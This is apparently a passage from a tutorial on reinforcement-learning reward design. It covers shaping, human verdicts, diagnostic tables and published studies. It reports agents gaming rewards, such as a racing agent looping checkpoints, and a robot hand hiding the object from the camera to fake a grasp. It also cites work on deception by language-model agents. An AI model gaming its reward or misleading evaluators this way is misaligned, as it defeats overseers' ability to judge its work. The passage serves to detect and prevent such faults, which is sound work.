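These intervals describe a single trained policy. Suppose five training runs produce policies that succeed in 19, 18, 18, 17 and 4 of 20 trials. Treating all 100 trials as one sample gives 76 percent, with an interval of 67 to 83 percent. None of the five success rates falls in that range, and one policy failed in 16 of its 20 trials. A plot should therefore show each run separately. More trials of the same policies would not show how often training fails.

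### Signs of trouble during training

The comparison shows whether the combination worked, but often not why it failed. The following signs can appear while training is still going on.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense return rises while success verdicts stay flat | The agent can earn the dense terms without succeeding | Add up the full reward for a recorded success and a high-scoring failure | Turn the hint into a potential, change the weights or repair the reward with comparisons |
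| The agent lingers near the goal | It earns a bonus at every step, or loses reward when the episode ends | Compare a lingering attempt with one that finishes promptly | Remove the bonus, and set final potentials to zero |
| The detector approves attempts that the person rejects | Success is rare, or the agent has found situations the detector wasn't trained on | Ask for fresh verdicts on recent approved attempts | Retrain the detector on those verdicts, or use it only as a filter |
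| Verdicts drift or arrive late | The person's standards change, or the program attaches verdicts to the wrong attempts | Show old recordings again, and compare the times of attempts and verdicts | Give the person fixed examples, and number every attempt |
| The agent never tries a better route | The hint favours a worse one | Train some runs without the hint, or demonstrate the other route | Change the hint or fade it out |

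The first sign isn't always a fault. A drone may learn to reach the pad long before it learns where to point its camera, so its distance reward can rise for a while without any successes. The calculation in the third column distinguishes this delay from a fault. If the recorded success has the higher total, the agent may only need more time, but if the failure does, more training will probably make things worse. The hovering drone and the circling bicycle have this fault. So does the racing agent that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention, which loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

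As the drone improves, the pilot may start to reject landings they would have approved a week earlier, so the approval rate can stay flat despite real progress. To detect this, a program can mix 30 old recordings in with the new ones for the pilot to judge again. If the pilot changes six verdicts, all from success to failure, their standards have probably risen. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all six would go the same way only about 3 percent of the time.

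If the person takes ten seconds to judge a flight and the next one has already begun, a program that assigns the verdict to the current flight will reward the wrong actions. The program should store each flight without its success reward and add the reward when the verdict for that flight arrives.

### Faults that experienced designers miss

Designers often find such problems by watching an agent, changing its reward and training it again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how well this works. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

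Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants added shaping. Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for the task.

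One participant chose a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these numbers, sensible as they look, is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at most steps. An agent that sets out for the food may become thirsty on the way and then lose 1 per step until it gets back to the water. Most participants (83 percent) judged how good each situation was in itself, and only about 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

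A designer who tested only the easier layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, would have missed 11 of the 16 faulty rewards. In that layout, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right policy, but only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works with one learning algorithm can fail with another. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each participant had tried. For 15 of the 22 participants in this analysis, one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final one with at least one algorithm. In a separate test, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

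A test of dense terms can be unfair if the designer tuned the learning rate and discount factor for the combined reward. The version that uses only verdicts needs its own settings, and repeating the test with a second algorithm would show whether the benefit depends on the first. However, Booth and colleagues studied only one small task and participants had just an hour, so their percentages may not apply to a robotics team that works on a reward for months.

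Published rewards have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and found that at least 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the original researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of those eight explained which terms were shaping and which defined the task.

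For nine rewards, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Seven gave the car that crashed a higher total. To test the other two, they calculated how much risk of crashing an agent would accept if it maximised each reward.

An example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, has suitable numbers for this calculation. A successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the probability of success, driving is worth as much as staying parked when

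10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

so p is 5/6. The agent should then drive even if it crashes on one trip in seven. By this kind of calculation, the strictest of the nine published rewards would still favour driving with about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine came from a racing game, where such standards don't apply.

One reason to keep crash penalties low during training is that an agent that drives badly may otherwise learn that the safest choice is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. Either approach lets the final reward reflect how much risk people would accept.

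They also warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. In one study they reviewed, the reward encouraged a racing car to stay in the centre of the track, and the study's researchers noted that this kept it from taking the best path. A plot that ends early would show the faster learning but might not show the lower peak performance.

### Checking a reward before training

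A designer can catch some of these faults without training an agent. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward agrees with a person's ranking of recorded attempts. For every pair of attempts that the person has compared, a program checks which one has the higher total reward. It then calculates

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

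In the driving example, a policy that succeeds on 90 percent of trips and crashes on the rest has an average reward of 9 − 5 = 4. This ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer the parked car. The four options (a successful trip, a crash, staying parked and the risky policy) form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as the person would and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

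Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the attempts start from the same state and the final potentials are zero. The designer can use this as a quick test of the code. If adding a potential changes the ranking of such attempts, the code probably calculates the shaping reward incorrectly.

The coefficient needs careful interpretation when the person mainly wants success. Suppose a person ranks 12 drone flights from best to worst, and the top two are successes. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure puts both successes above the ten failures, which gives 20 correct pairs. The other 46 pairs are tied, so the coefficient is only 20/√(66 × 20), or 0.55. A dense reward that orders every pair correctly except one, placing the best failure above the second success, scores 0.97. Yet this reward could train the drone to nearly succeed rather than succeed. The designer should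 therefore look at the pairs that the reward and the person order differently, especially any failure that scores above a success.

In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly judged which of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty was better. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised this only to 95 percent. Coefficients from 12 attempts at this task were close to those from 1,200, so the person may not have to rank many. But a program ranked the attempts in the study, and the reported times don't include the work of ranking.

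In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with real human comparisons. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips, and 11 practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match those preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, while the other five saw only the clips' total rewards. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20 percent of the time in the other group.

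That evaluation used 125 flights per reward, but the comparison depends on only 11 people, and the results within each group varied widely. The coefficient also didn't reduce the work much. Participants who saw it found the task less demanding, but they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

### When the verdict is wrong

All of these checks rely on the person's judgement, which can also be mistaken. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people judged from video a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI describes how the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

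Dense terms can't correct a human verdict that approves a false grasp. Suppose real grasps succeed 60 percent of the time, while the false grasp gets approval 90 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for approval, the false grasp is worth 0.9 on average and the real one 0.6. Adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best under the verdicts the agent receives, so the false grasp remains the best policy. If the potential rewards the hand for getting closer to the object in the camera image, it may also help the agent find the false grasp sooner. A force sensor could show that the hand is empty, but its reading should overrule the verdict rather than add a small bonus.

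The comparison of four rewards could miss this problem too. If the evaluators watch from the same camera that was used in training, they will repeat the earlier mistake, and the combined reward will appear to have saved feedback. The final evaluation needs a more reliable way to judge success than the one used in training, such as a second camera or an inspection of the object.

The researchers solved the problem with the hand just by adding thick white lines to the image so that people could judge depth. Newer systems still have similar problems. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an image-and-text model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered. People who inspected the clips noticed this, and that study's researchers recorded the clips again from other angles.

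Two of the researchers also rated how much of each task the simulated robots had completed. The table shows how closely these ratings matched the benchmark scores.

| Tasks | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Meta-World: robot-arm tasks | 0.78 |
| Assistax: helping a patient | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: humanoid robots | 0.26 |

A video can show whether a robot arm has pushed a button down, but not how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. One policy that scored well for scratching an itch applied more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. The raters agreed well about completion, with a correlation of 0.83 across all tasks, so agreement between two people who watch the same video doesn't show that the video contains enough information.

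The benchmark can also be flawed. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, hand-scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as the best trained policies. Some of the low correlation there may arise because people correctly gave low ratings to behaviour that the benchmark rewards.

Some errors become visible only after the grasp, so the robot can lift the object and hold it for two seconds before the person decides whether the grasp succeeded. At ten steps a second, this adds 20 steps to the attempt, and with γ = 0.99 it reduces the value of the success reward at the moment of the grasp by about 18 percent. This small reduction is worth accepting because a robot with an empty hand can't pass the test.

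Other consequences, such as whether a chatbot's advice turned out well, take days to appear. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes between people who see only part of what happened and people who misjudge what will happen next. A second camera helps with the first problem, but the second requires people to give their verdict after the consequences are known. For language-model agents, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports less deception when training penalises problems found in the full record of an agent's actions instead of judging only the outcome.

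When carefully inspecting every attempt would take too long, a person can inspect a random sample of the approved ones. For about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false grasp, the person needs to inspect 14 if 20 percent of approved grasps are false, or 59 if 5 percent are. The sample should come from recent attempts, because the agent may discover a false grasp late in training. After finding one, the person should also recheck similar attempts in the agent's memory, since the agent will otherwise keep learning from the old verdicts on them.
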